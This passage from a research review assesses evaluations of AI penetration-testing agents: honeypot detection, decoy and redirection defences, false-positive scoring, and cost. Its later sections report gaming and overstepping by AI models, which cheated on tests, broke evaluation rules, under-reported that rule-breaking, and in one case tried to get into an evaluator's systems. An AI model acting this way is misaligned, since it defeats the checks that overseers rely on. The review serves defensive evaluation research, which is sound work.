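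There is no such evidence for the other four services, because the test included no real industrial equipment. A program that labelled every industrial service a honeypot without looking at it would have been right all 864 times. The four services account for 747 of the 790 additional identifications, or 95% of the improvement. Cordeiro and colleagues acknowledge that they can't report how often the agent would mistake a real industrial device for a honeypot. They also cite a census estimate that about one in five apparent industrial devices on the internet are honeypots or otherwise anomalous. When most devices are real, even a modest false-alarm rate could make many of the agent's honeypot labels wrong.

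Two existing agents that were given no clues also scored low. PentestGPT identified 106 of the 1,008 honeypots (11%) and gave a verdict on only 382, mostly because its tools couldn't get a response from the industrial services. HackingBuddy, which attacks only remote-login services, identified 31 of 198 (16%). These scores therefore combine failures to recognise a honeypot with failures to examine it.

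### Capability or elicitation?

A low score may mean that a model lacks an ability, or that the test didn't get the model to use it. Evaluators use the term "elicitation" for getting a model to show what it can do, and improving the prompt is one of the simplest methods.

Rouxii contains some evidence that an agent can recognise some decoys without any clues. The model Gemma 4 identified all 48 remote-login honeypots it faced and accepted all 48 real services. But it identified none of the 288 other honeypots, so the ability to recognise one sort of decoy evidently doesn't carry over to all of them.

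Cordeiro and colleagues argue that the framing of the evidence limits detection, because the raw signs were present at almost the same rate in both versions. Elsewhere they describe a gap in the models' knowledge of less common protocols, which seems to explain most of the improvement better, because the prompt told the models what the signs meant and how to classify them. The 97% therefore measures how the models perform with reference material, and they may do worse without it.

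A prompt that warned of honeypots but gave no clues would help separate the two explanations. Rouxii includes only a partial version of this test. After the agent classified the services, the team asked for its next action, once without a warning and once after saying that honeypots were present. Without clues, the warning changed 183 of 795 planned attacks (23%) to avoidance. With clues, it changed 234 of 584 (40%). Both figures include planned attacks on real services, so they show that the warning made the agent more cautious, but not that it avoided the decoys in particular.

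The 19% score is more informative than the 97% about an agent that nobody has prepared for decoys. It is too low as an estimate of what a determined attacker could do, because much of the research on recognising honeypots is public and easy to add to a prompt. The 97% may be too high for an attacker who doesn't know which honeypot software to expect. Some newer honeypots use a language model to write their replies, and *Honeyval* (2026) is a framework for evaluating them. Cordeiro and colleagues didn't test any of these, and clues about the fixed behaviour of older programs may be less useful against them.

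## Do decoys stop agents during a live attack?

In a live attack, an agent may touch a decoy, the defender may detect the agent as a result, and the agent may fail to reach its goal. Studies often treat these three outcomes as one, but an agent can still reach its goal after touching a decoy and being detected.

Tracebit, a company that sells decoys, gave ten models limited access to a cloud account that contained canaries, which are fake credentials or files that send an alert when anyone uses them. According to Brucato (2026), in *Webinar*, the agents took 14 minutes on average to gain administrator rights, across 951 runs. In 95.9% of successful runs, a canary had already sent an alert, a median of eight minutes before the agent's first critical action. The alerts exposed these agents but didn't stop them, evidently because nothing cut them off. If every alert had immediately ended the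 attack, only about 4% of the successes would have remained.

Detection can be useful even when the attack continues. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) used honeypot services to correctly identify which of 15 models an attacking agent was using about 90% of the time. However, a high detection rate does not show that decoys prevent break-ins.

### A decoy compared with a repair

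Most studies compare using decoys with having no defence. *Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, 2026) also compared using decoys with repairing the weakness. The target was a small web service with a debugging page that leaked a working key to its protected records.

In an exploratory test, Ghifiardi left the leak open and placed decoys beside it, including a fake key in a backup file. The attacker, an agent running a model with 9.7 billion parameters, ran once without decoys, once with fixed decoys and once with decoys that produced endless leads. In both runs with decoys, the agent ignored them, read the real key and exported the records in six requests. Without decoys, it found the key but tried the wrong addresses until its time ran out.

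Success rose from zero without decoys to 100% with them, but three runs are too few to show that the decoys caused the rise. The two runs with decoys also started from the same random seed and used exactly the same number of requests and tokens, so they are close to being one observation. They do show that an agent may never touch a decoy if it first finds a real weakness that gives it what it needs.

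In the main experiment, Ghifiardi put the bait where the leak had been. An agent running the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 attacked the service 20 times under each of three conditions. Its instructions named the pages to look at and the address for exporting records, so it didn't have to search for the weakness.

| Condition | What the debugging page did | Records exported | Attacker cut off |
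|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | Leaked a real key | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Repair | Nothing, because it was gone | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Repair and decoy | Gave out a fake key whose use blocked the client for 15 minutes | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

The repair alone prevented as many thefts as the repair with the decoy. Without the repair-only condition, the decoy would have appeared to prevent every theft, because all 20 pairs of sessions would differ in the same direction only about twice in a million times if the decoy had no effect (2 × 0.5^20). The decoy did identify and block the attacker in 19 sessions. In the other session, the agent read the bait but submitted a different key, which the service rejected.

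Ghifiardi concludes that prevention comes from closing real weaknesses. That is true of this service, but the experiment couldn't have shown otherwise, because once the only weakness was closed, the agent had no way in and the decoy had nothing left to prevent. A real system may have a second weakness that nobody has found. If the agent tried the fake key before finding it, the block might protect the records. Testing this would require a service with one leak replaced by a fake key and another left open.

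Another test measured how fast an alert can stop an attacker. Ghifiardi gave the attacking client a valid key, so that only an alert could prevent the export, and had it log in to a honeypot. The system refused the client's next export within 303 milliseconds of the start of the login, while a legitimate client completed all 100 of its requests. A block this fast would fit within the eight minutes that Tracebit's canaries provided. However, a script made these requests in a fixed order. The test therefore doesn't show that an agent would touch the honeypot before taking the records, and the agent in the exploratory test would never have triggered a block.

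Ghifiardi also ran groups of agents against the service. In one run, three of the five attackers used the fake key within a minute of receiving it and lost access, while the other two kept theirs. No records left the system, but the decoy wasn't the only reason, since the agents sent all 90 of their export requests to an address that didn't exist.

In another run, a legitimate agent had the correct key in its instructions but used one that looked leaked, and was blocked. Honeypots depend on legitimate users never touching them, which this agent did. Ghifiardi therefore recommends short, reversible blocks.

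### Decoys beside a weakness that stays open

In *AgentTrap*, Wang, Yu and Sun (2026) tested decoys on a web application whose real weakness stayed reachable throughout. They added a honeypot page that ordinary users would have no reason to visit. A model wrote the page's replies based on what the agent had done so far. Once the agent seemed committed, the replies were designed to make it reveal its own API key, the credential that gives it access to its language model.

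The experiment covered eight agents, each run three times with each of two models, which gave 48 runs per condition. In the "fixed decoy" condition, the page always gave the same reply. In "fixed escalation", the replies adapted to the agent, but the request for the key always came after three interactions.

| Agents | No defence | Fixed decoy | Fixed escalation | AgentTrap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
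| CAI and PentestAgent | 11 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 8 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| The other six | 35 of 36 | 32 of 36 | 35 of 36 | 33 of 36 |
| All eight | 46 of 48 (95.8%) | 44 of 48 (91.7%) | 43 of 48 (89.6%) | 38 of 48 (79.2%) |

AgentTrap lowered success by 17 percentage points, with a rough 95% interval from 4 to 29. Its 12.5-point advantage over the fixed decoy could be due to chance. The effect also varied widely between agents. CAI and PentestAgent account for six of the eight lost successes, mostly in runs with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, where the two agents went from five successes in six runs to none. The other six agents' results hardly changed.

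The honeypot obtained the agent's API key in nine runs (18.8%), all with CAI or PentestAgent, but the agent sometimes also captured the flag. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, PentestAgent captured the flag in all three runs and exposed its key in one of them. CAI captured the flag in two of three runs and exposed its key in two, so it did both in at least one run. A defender who counted every obtained key as a success would therefore include runs in which the attack succeeded.

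*AgentSnare* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), by a different team, reports complete prevention. The team ran a newer version of PentestGPT with four models against 15 web applications from CVE-Bench. Each agent had three runs per application, with 200 tool calls per run. The table shows how many of the 15 applications each agent exploited at least once (pass@3).

| Attacking model | No defence | Fixed decoys | Cowrie | HoneyLLMd | AgentSnare |
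|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13 | 13 | 9 | 7 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| MiniMax M3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| GLM-5.3 | 11 | 11 | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| All (of 60) | 29 | 29 | 19 | 13 | 0 |

The fixed decoys were 13 planted items, such as misleading files and instructions aimed at the model. Cowrie is an older honeypot that imitates a command line with prepared replies, and HoneyLLMd uses a language model to adapt its replies. AgentSnare builds a fake system as the agent explores it. A small model, trained on simulated attacks, generates whatever the agent looks for next, and a separate program stores every made-up fact so that later replies stay consistent.

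The 13 fixed items had no effect on the number of exploited applications. Wang and colleagues found from the agents' logs that agents ignored six of them because they were irrelevant to what the agent was trying at the time. Agents dropped another five after one or two checks, and skipped the last two because they already had a confirmed route into the real application. Ghifiardi's agent, which had a real key within reach, behaved the same way.

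The real weakness was open throughout the AgentSnare experiment, and only half of the agents' tool calls (49.9%) went to the decoy. Even after an agent first entered the decoy, 43% of its remaining calls went elsewhere. But agents claimed to have completed the task 724 times, and 648 of those claims (89.5%) relied on evidence from the decoy. Agents may have failed because they ran out of calls or because they believed they had already succeeded. Wang and colleagues don't separate these explanations, but running the agents without decoys and with only 100 calls would help. If Claude Opus 4.6 still exploited most of its 13 applications, calls lost to the decoy couldn't explain the fall to zero.

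Some of the zeros are weak evidence that the defence works, because in 31 of the 60 model-application pairs the agent failed even without any defence. In the 29 pairs where it could succeed, zero successes are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 12%.

Wang and colleagues also tested an attacker that was warned to look for deception, based on Rouxii and running GPT-5.4. It exploited three of the 15 applications without a defence, one with HoneyLLMd and none with AgentSnare. The warning made it more careful, as 78% of its completion claims relied on the decoy, compared with 97% for the ordinary GPT-5.4 agent. But this is a weak test of whether suspicion helps an agent escape the decoys, because the attacker exploited only three applications even without a defence. Using Opus 4.6 would have made the test stronger.

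### Sending the attacker to a copy

An agent that faces added decoys can still succeed if it ignores them or returns to the real target in time. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (Roh, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) describes a defense that removes this possibility once it detects an attacker. Before the attack, a model reads the application's source code, plans decoys and lists the parts an attacker is most likely to target. During the attack, a router watches each client and, once it classifies one as an attacker, sends all of that client's later requests to an isolated copy of the application with a fake secret.

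This differs from adding decoys because it doesn't depend on what the agent prefers. An agent that recognises every decoy and attacks only the real weakness will still fail if the router has already moved it. To succeed, the agent has to finish the exploit before the router identifies it.

Roh and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.8 on 40 web vulnerabilities from CVE-Bench. They then tested ARTEX, an attack framework that criminals and spies have used, on the same 40 and on 20 new ones. ARTEX used DeepSeek-V4-Flash as its model. Each attacker had one run per task in each condition.

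| Attacker and tasks | Real target, no defence | Real target, with redirection | Copy only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, 40 CVE-Bench tasks | 26 | 5 | Not recorded |
| ARTEX, the same 40 | 20 | 0 | 14 |
| ARTEX, 20 new tasks | 15 | 0 | 12 |

In the ARTEX runs, many of the agent's exploits worked, but on the copy rather than the real target. Redirecting the agent therefore left much of its ability to exploit intact. A test that counted only exploits of the real target would have recorded these runs as failed attacks and understated the agent's skill.

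The team developed the defence on the tasks used for the Opus 4.8 results, and Opus 4.8 also planned the decoys, so the new tasks are a fairer test. Only 31 of the 40 ARTEX runs in the second row were valid under redirection, though none of the invalid runs the team recorded broke into the real target either. On the tasks that ARTEX solved without the defence and attempted validly with it, its true success rate against the defence could still be as high as 11.6%.

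The decoys' own contribution is unclear. The router identified ARTEX after a median of six requests on the CVE-Bench tasks and five on the new ones. In 28 of 51 valid runs, it did so because the agent sent attack traffic to a part of the real application that the plan had marked as risky. In those runs, the system worked as an intrusion detector and didn't need a decoy. In the other 23, it identified the agent through a decoy or fake page.

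Roh and colleagues also did not test having the router block the client instead of redirecting it. Blocking at the same moment might have protected the real application equally well, as repair did in Ghifiardi's experiment. Unlike blocking, though, redirection can mislead the attacker. ARTEX reported a planted secret as genuine in 30 of 110 valid runs, 20 of them without any working exploit. Opus 4.8 never submitted one in 80 runs.

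In the experiment, the router could link all of the attacker's requests to the same client. A real attacker could change its address and start again as an unknown visitor. The router can also be slow to react. On one task, it let through more than 31,000 requests before ARTEX opened a decoy, and the real application survived only because those requests went to an address that didn't exist. A program that imitated ordinary browsing was never redirected, but it didn't log in, search or upload files as real users do.

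### What honeypots cost an attacker

*LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots* measures how much of its budget an agent spends on a honeypot before deciding whether to stay. The test network had eight honeypots and twelve real vulnerable machines. The agent used OpenAI's o3-mini and could spend between $1 and $5 on the model per run.

An agent with no stopping rule spent an average of $0.50 on each honeypot it entered, while one that checked whether the host was a honeypot as soon as it got in spent about $0.04. The check correctly classified all 16 hosts it examined, but it relied on a difference between honeypots and real machines that the researchers had configured themselves. Other honeypots might take much longer to identify.

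The table compares ways of choosing targets with a budget of $5. The full method screens hosts before attacking, checks them after breaking in, and gives lower priority to hosts that have already cost a lot. Each row shows the total number of real machines taken over in three runs. The maximum is 12 because this agent could get into only four of the real machines.

| Method | Real machines taken over | Average spent on honeypots per run |
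|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 7 | $0.20 |
| Equal budget for every host | 9 | $0.23 |
| Full method | 11 | $0.18 |
| Full method without screening | 10 | $0.61 |
| Full method without the later check | 8 | $0.31 |

Removing the screening more than tripled the agent's spending on honeypots, to 12% of its budget, but led to only one fewer success across three runs. The loss mattered more with a small budget. With $1, the agent that divided its budget equally spent almost a quarter of it on honeypots. But every method achieved only one takeover in three runs at that budget, so honeypots were probably not the main obstacle.

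The study also has no condition without honeypots, so it does not show whether the eight honeypots reduced the number of real machines the agent took over. It does show how an attacker can devote fewer resources to honeypots.

Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay* (2026) gives a clearer example of a trap that slowed an agent without stopping it. The company tested seven models in 773 runs in a cloud environment, with a two-hour limit. One trap, which gave agents encrypted material to crack, raised GLM-5.3's average time to its first objective from 4 minutes to 31, but the agent still reached an objective in all ten runs. With a 20-minute limit, the trap would probably have appeared to stop the agent.

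### Human attackers and the effect of a warning

The older evidence on decoys comes from studies of human attackers. In *The Tularosa Study*, Ferguson-Walter, Shade and colleagues gave more than 130 professional red-teamers two days to attack a simulated network. They varied whether the network contained decoys and whether participants were told that it might. This made four groups, including one that was warned about decoys when there were none (*Informing Autonomous Deception Systems with Cyber Expert Performance Data*, 2021).

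*A Descriptive Model for Modelling Attacker Decision-Making in Cyber-Deception* (2025) quotes figures in which participants who faced decoys without a warning set off significantly more decoy alerts. Those alerts measure contact with decoys and detection of the attacker. Ferguson-Walter (2022) reports in *Imposing a Cyber Penalty Against Attackers with Cyber Deception* that decoys also slowed and confused experienced attackers. Belief in deception had a separate effect, as red-teamers who thought it was present expressed confusion and self-doubt more often.

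A warning could therefore help an attacker avoid decoys, but it could also make the attacker distrust real targets. Tracebit's first benchmark repeated the comparison between warned and unwarned attackers, using AI agents. This is the live experiment that hrbrmstr contrasts with the questionnaire answers in *Hacking the Hackers*. Success dropped sharply after a warning, which suggests that the warning hurt at least some models more than it helped them. Tracebit's public summaries of the benchmark don't give the size of the drop.

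The company's later study measured the effect of a related trick, in which researchers planted a fake security report that described real targets as canaries. GPT-5.6 Cyber and models from the Kimi, Qwen and DeepSeek families reached an objective in 39 of 40 runs with ordinary canaries alone, but in only 2 of 40 with the fake report. Some agents believed the report and stopped, even though the weaknesses had not been hidden or repaired and they could still have exploited them.

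### Why results range from no effect to complete prevention

How well a decoy fits the agent's current plan seems to matter a great deal. The AgentSnare experiments provide the best evidence, because the same agents attacked the same applications with each defence. Agents exploited 19 pairs with Cowrie, 13 with HoneyLLMd and 0 with AgentSnare. All three had the same entrance, so the difference must come mostly from what happened after the agent entered. In a smaller test with another model, agents exploited four of 15 applications when a general-purpose model invented each reply separately, and one when a program kept the replies consistent. That difference could be chance, but it also suggests that fit matters.

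The difficulty of the real target may explain why AgentTrap had a smaller effect than AgentSnare, although both adapt to the agent. Without a defence, agents succeeded in 96% of single runs against the AgentTrap application, but in only 48% of pairs in the AgentSnare experiments, even with three runs per pair. An agent that can exploit the real weakness quickly has less reason to explore a decoy, and loses less if it does. Neither team varied the difficulty of the target while keeping the decoy the same, so this is a guess.

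The effect also depends on the model, and stronger models may be harder to stop. When Tracebit combined all nine of its traps, the share of runs that reached an objective fell from 70 of 71 to 13 of 70. The four models that the fake report had misled reached no objectives in 40 runs, while OpenAI's Astra reached at least one in 8 of 10. Astra took an average of 81 minutes instead of 9 and completed fewer than half as many objectives. Tracebit says that more capable models are harder to deceive. The company has a commercial interest in the results, used a single environment, and ran each model only about ten times per condition. All of its comparisons also start from an environment that already contains canaries, so they measure the effect of the added traps rather than of decoys in general.

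Some decoys work only on certain models. Lagonsin (2026), in *Tracebit says context bombs can derail AI cyber attacks*, describes canaries containing a short text meant to trigger a model's safety guardrails. In 152 runs with five models, one such text cut the share of runs that gained administrator rights from 57% to 5%. The agent stops because its model refuses to continue, not because the decoy has misled it about where to attack. An attacker whose model has no such guardrails would presumably be unaffected.

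## How should results be scored when some targets have nothing to find?

In the redirection experiment, ARTEX sometimes reported a planted secret as genuine. A client using it to test a network would have had to investigate each of these false positives. A success rate doesn't show this problem, because it counts only the vulnerable targets an agent breaks into.

### Precision and the base rate

Suppose 5 of a network's 100 services are vulnerable, and an agent reports 80% of the vulnerable services and 10% of the others. On average, it produces 4 true reports (0.8 × 5) and 9.5 false ones (0.1 × 95), so only about 30% of its reports are true.

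That 30% is the agent's precision, the share of its reports that are true. Its recall, the share of the real weaknesses that it reports, is 80%. The base rate is the share of services that are vulnerable to begin with, here 5%. If r is recall, b is the base rate and f is the false-alarm rate (the share of sound services the agent wrongly reports), then

precision = r·b / (r·b + f·(1−b)).

The same agent would have a precision of 53% on a host with one vulnerable service among eight, 89% on a network where half the services were vulnerable, and 100% where all of them were. A client therefore can't learn much about the agent's precision on a well-maintained network from a test full of weaknesses. To reach 80% precision where 5% of services are vulnerable, this agent would have to cut its false-alarm rate from 10% to about 1%.

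According to the survey *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026), a high false-positive rate can overload the analysts who check the reports, while a high rate of missed weaknesses makes an autonomous detector unsafe to rely on. Combining the two error rates in one score is difficult. The agent in the example classifies 89.5% of services correctly, but an agent that never reports anything would score higher, at 95%.

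*Can Open-Source LLM Agents Replace Static Application Security Testing Tools?* (2026) studies agents that look for weaknesses in source code and scores them by recall minus the false-positive rate. If that rate means the share of sound items wrongly reported, the example agent scores 0.70. Agents that report nothing or everything score zero, which is an improvement. But the 0.70 stays the same at every base rate, so readers can't tell from it that most of the agent's reports on this network are false. Publishing recall and the false-alarm rate separately is more useful, because readers can then calculate the precision for their own networks.

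### Targets with nothing to find

Measuring the false-alarm rate requires negative controls, which are targets with no vulnerability to find. One kind is a patched copy of a vulnerable service. The two differ only in the patch, so an agent that reports both as vulnerable is probably recognising the software rather than detecting the weakness.

Patched copies can also show whether an exploit used the intended weakness. Conde and colleagues note that the benchmarks BountyBench and CyberGym run exploits against both a vulnerable and a patched version. An exploit that works on both must have succeeded some other way.

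Some tests have needed such a check. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, describe a search through old test logs at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In at least 4.8% of the logs from the center's internal version of CVE-Bench, a model had passed by cheating, for example by crashing the server instead of exploiting the vulnerability. Fan and colleagues report that agents could pass one type of task in the original CVE-Bench without exploiting the target. Success rates dropped by 10% after the benchmark's maintainers fixed this. Both shortcuts would presumably have worked on patched copies too, so running the tests on patched copies would have exposed them.

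A host with no weakness tests whether an agent can search and conclude that there is nothing to find. *Patch2Vuln* (2026) tests an agent that compares a program before and after an update and tries to work out which vulnerability the update fixed. In two of its five comparable controls, the files were identical. In the other three, the updates changed 20, 303 and 727 functions, but not as part of an announced security fix.

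The agent correctly answered "unknown" on all five controls. An agent that always answered "unknown" would have done equally well, so this result is informative only because the tested agent also located the vulnerability in 10 of 20 real cases. Five controls are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, since the true rate could still be as high as about 52%. To show that the rate is below the 1% needed in the earlier example, an agent would have to examine about 350 services with no vulnerability and raise no false alarms.

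Testers also have to decide when an answer of "nothing found" deserves credit. They need to tell the agent that this answer is acceptable, and the agent's log should show that it examined the service. In the TermiBench study, PentestGPT often failed to scan its target. If reporting nothing were enough to earn credit, it would have had a perfect score on hosts with no vulnerabilities.

Flags also stop agents from getting credit for invented successes on secure hosts, which have no flag to capture. But testers usually ignore agents' wrong submissions. On CyberExplorer, only 18% of the flags Qwen3 submitted were correct, compared with 90% for Claude Opus 4.5. Every service there was vulnerable, so the wrong submissions were mistakes about what counts as a flag rather than false alarms about secure services.

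### Scoring targets with several weaknesses

*From Controlled to the Wild*, by Conde and colleagues, scores agents on the weaknesses they report instead of the flags they capture. Experts list the known weaknesses of each target, and a language model identifies the entries each report could match. An algorithm then pairs reports with entries so that each weakness counts only once. Further reports of the same weakness are duplicates, and reports that match nothing are false positives. To check the method, experts judged 50 reports, half true and half false. The model chosen for matching misclassified about one of them on average.

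The experiment used three web applications with 108 known weaknesses in total. The team tested Claude Code and two open-source penetration-testing agents, Strix and PentAGI, in nine combinations of agent and model, and ran each combination three times. No combination found every known weakness in a single run.

To combine precision (P) and recall (R), Conde and colleagues use two standard scores:

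F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

F0.5 = 1.25PR / (0.25P + R).

F1 treats precision and recall as equally important, while F0.5 gives more weight to precision. The agent in the 100-service example would score 0.43 on F1 and 0.34 on F0.5. The table compares the four combinations with the best F1 scores. The paper's text gives precision only for Claude Code, but the others can be calculated from the published differences.

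| Agent and model | Precision | Recall, compared with Strix | F1, compared with Strix | F0.5, compared with Strix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 81% | +19 points | +17 points | +8 points |
| PentAGI, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | +17 points | +12 points | −0.3 points |
| PentAGI, GPT-5.4 | 82% | +3 points | +2 points | −2 points |
| Strix, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95% | – | – | – |

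PentAGI with Sonnet is well ahead of Strix on F1 but level with it on F0.5, so which is better depends on how much a false report matters to the user. With only three runs each, even the 12-point difference in F1 could be due to chance (p = 0.058).

False positives matter more when an agent runs repeatedly, because false reports accumulate while pass@k can only rise. If the agent in the 100-service example ran five times, with independent errors, and kept every report, it would almost certainly find all five weaknesses. But it would also wrongly report 41% of the sound services (1 − 0.9^5), and its precision would drop from 30% to 11%.

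Real agents probably repeat some of their mistakes, which would slow this decline. When Conde and colleagues merged three runs, Strix with Sonnet nearly doubled its recall and remained fairly precise. But PentAGI with Sonnet collected so many false positives that its F0.5 score fell below the average of its separate runs.

These precision figures are probably higher than agents would achieve on an ordinary network, because all three applications are practice targets with at least 20 known weaknesses each. On the application with the fewest weaknesses, even agents that reported little had high false-positive rates. The precision figures could also be too low, because the experts' list may be incomplete. Conde and colleagues therefore recommend that experts regularly review unmatched reports and update the list.

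### Humans and agents on a live network

In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) had ten security professionals and several AI agents each search a large university's computer science networks, where most of the about 8,000 hosts were presumably not vulnerable. Lin and colleagues built one of the agents, ARTEMIS, which runs several sub-agents in parallel and checks findings before submitting them. They ran it once with GPT-5 and once with a mixture of models. The numbers of valid reports in the table are calculated from the published percentages.

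| Tester | Reports | Valid | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten professionals together | 71 | 69 | 97% |
| ARTEMIS, several models | 11 | 9 | 82% |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 11 | 6 | 55% |
| Codex, GPT-5 | 7 | 4 | 57% |
| CyAgent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 | 4 | 57% |
| CyAgent, GPT-5 | 5 | 4 | 80% |

Eight of the ten professionals submitted no invalid reports. Together, the agents had a precision of 66% (27 of 41 reports were valid). The difference between the agents and the professionals is too large to be chance, but 11 reports are too few to compare the two versions of ARTEMIS. Three other agents found nothing and raised no false alarms, because Claude Code and MAPTA refused the task and Incalmo stalled.

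The low base rate helps explain how a few mistakes could greatly reduce the agents' precision. ARTEMIS with GPT-5 submitted five invalid reports, nearly half of its total. Yet even if it had examined only 1,000 of the 8,000 hosts, this would be one false alarm per 200 hosts. In one case, ARTEMIS mistook being sent back to the login page for a successful login, and reported that it had logged in with a default password.

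Lin and colleagues ranked the participants by the difficulty and severity of their findings and deducted nothing for invalid reports. ARTEMIS with several models came second with 95.2 points, ahead of a professional with 90.0. If they had deducted three points per invalid report, the same number they gave for medium severity, that version would have come third. The GPT-5 version scored 53.2, just ahead of a professional who submitted four reports, all valid, and scored 53.0. Deducting a tenth of a point per invalid report would have reversed that order.

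The study can't measure recall, because nobody knows how many weaknesses the network had. The professionals found 49 different ones, most of which only one or two people noticed, so there were probably more. The test was also easier than a real attack, since IT staff knew about it and approved actions they would normally have blocked.

### Did the flag come from an attack?

A correct flag shows that the agent didn't make up its success, but it doesn't prove that the agent exploited anything. In *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026) examined the logs of six models on 240 challenges from four benchmarks, including Cybench. For each log, they identified the first step that exploited the target and the first place the flag appeared. If the exploit came first, they counted the flag as the result of an executed attack.

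Of the 1,056 flags that the models recovered, 72.9% came from executed attacks. For another 10.9%, a person confirmed that the model had worked out the flag in its written reasoning. The remaining 16.2% had neither kind of support. Most of these (151) were flags that the agent could see without demonstrating an attack, and 17 came from memory or an outside source. An agent that reads an exposed flag has done nothing wrong, but its success isn't evidence of skill at exploitation.

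Counting only executed attacks lowered each model's score by 17.4 to 22.6 percentage points. (Milner and colleagues write these as percentages, but they fit the study's totals only as percentage points.) The stricter scoring also changed the models' ranking, which had a correlation of 0.60 with the original. With six models, a few small differences could produce such a change. The stricter scoring also penalizes agents too harshly on puzzles they can legitimately solve by reasoning.

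Language models did the labelling, which adds some uncertainty. When security researchers judged a sample of 92 cases without seeing the labels, they agreed with 93.5% of the "genuine solve" labels but only 86.7% of the "captured without an exploit" labels. On very simple challenges, even a human reviewer can't always tell an exploit from a shortcut.

Two of the published examples are effectively accidental negative controls, because the agents had nothing to attack. In a Cybench run, Claude Opus 4.8 couldn't connect to the target, but it found the competition organisers' solution online and copied the flag. On another challenge, DeepSeek V4 Pro couldn't download the program it was supposed to examine, so it called the challenge well known and produced the flag from memory. Ordinary scoring would have recorded both runs as successes.

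Testers can withhold the target and see what score remains. Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) did this in *Beyond Success Rate* with BOTS v1, a public set of questions about recorded attacks that defenders answer by searching logs. GPT-5.5 earned 55% of the points with no tools or logs, and 81% when it could search. GPT-5.6 Luna earned 13% without tools and 84% with them. Luna's higher score therefore seems to depend much more on evidence in the logs than GPT-5.5's does, though a model can also guess some answers from the wording of the questions.

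### Rule-breaking and a task with no solution

Looking up a published solution often breaks a test's rules as well. In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported how often models tried to reach a flag through actions that were out of scope or prohibited. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates for each model:

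| Model | Runs with an attempt to break the rules |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

Each model had 475 runs, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. A language model checked the logs and may have missed some attempts to break the rules, so AISI treats the rates as lower bounds. AISI found no clear link between how capable a model was and how often it broke the rules.

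These rates include failed attempts, so readers shouldn't subtract them from the models' scores. AISI's staff also read the logs behind its published results, and to the best of their knowledge no successful cheating has inflated those results. Asking the models whether they had cheated would not have been enough, because they didn't reliably report breaking the rules and described it as wrong less than half the time.

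A configuration mistake made one of the tasks unsolvable. The model kept trying and eventually ran code on an outside service in an attempt to get into AISI's own evaluation systems. This set off a security alert but did no damage.

Deliberately unsolvable tasks could provoke the same behaviour, especially if the agent has no way to report that it found nothing. Testers who use negative controls need to accept "nothing found" as an answer and isolate the test from other systems. But this is a single case, and AISI doesn't report whether models break the rules more often on tasks without a solution.

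### What a true finding costs

Agents also spend money examining services that have no vulnerability, and a success rate doesn't include that spending. Kassianik and colleagues measured how success depends on budget, using 39 Cybench challenges with three runs each. They allowed most models up to $2.10 per run, then used the same logs to calculate how many runs would have succeeded with a limit of $0.80. The table also gives the models' scores on BOTS v1 with full tools.

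| Model | Cybench, $0.80 limit | Cybench, $2.10 limit | Cost per solved challenge, $2.10 limit | BOTS v1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 94.0% | $1.16 | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 76.1% | 86.3% | $1.45 | 73.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.6% | 74.4% | $3.18 | 93.9% |

The lower limit doesn't change the order of these three models on Cybench, but it widens the gap between DeepSeek v4 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8 from 12 points to 21. DeepSeek with the lower limit slightly outperforms Opus with the higher one. The agents didn't know their budgets, so one that planned for $0.80 might have scored higher.

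The ranking depends more on the task than on the budget. Claude Opus 4.8 ranked last of the three at attacking but first at investigating attacks, where it was also the cheapest per point.

Cost per solved challenge can mislead when a model refuses to work. GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest, at $0.42, but it refused in 106 of 117 runs and solved only 9.4% of the challenges. After OpenAI verified the testers' account, the model solved 87.2% in a later run. Its cost was low in the first test because it gave up early on nearly every challenge, much as an agent that reports nothing gets a perfect false-alarm rate.

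Every Cybench challenge has a solution, so these costs don't include searching targets with nothing to find or checking false reports. Checking can add a lot to the cost of each valid finding in the ARTEMIS results. At the published hourly costs, ten hours of the GPT-5 version cost about $182, or $30 per valid finding, and ten hours of the version with several models cost about $590, or $66 per valid finding. If an expert spent an hour checking each report, at the $60 an hour that Lin and colleagues give for a professional tester, both versions would cost about $140 per valid finding.

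## What do harder environments show about progress from one model to the next?

A single score, even one that accounts for false reports and cost, doesn't show why a newer model scored higher than its predecessor. The newer model may fail less often at attacks its predecessor could already manage, or it may be able to carry out attacks its predecessor couldn't. Breaking the results down by tier can help distinguish the two.

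Suppose an old model solves 50% of easy tasks and 5% of hard ones, an average of 27.5%. One successor solves 90% and 5%, and another solves 50% and 45%, so both average 47.5%. The first has become more reliable but can do little that is new, which matters most to the owners of poorly protected networks. The second has gained an ability that the easy tasks don't require, such as following a long plan. Its unchanged score on easy tasks could also mean that it saw the hard tasks' solutions in training, because a real improvement would normally help with easy tasks too. A successor that scored 90% and 45% would be evidence of general progress.

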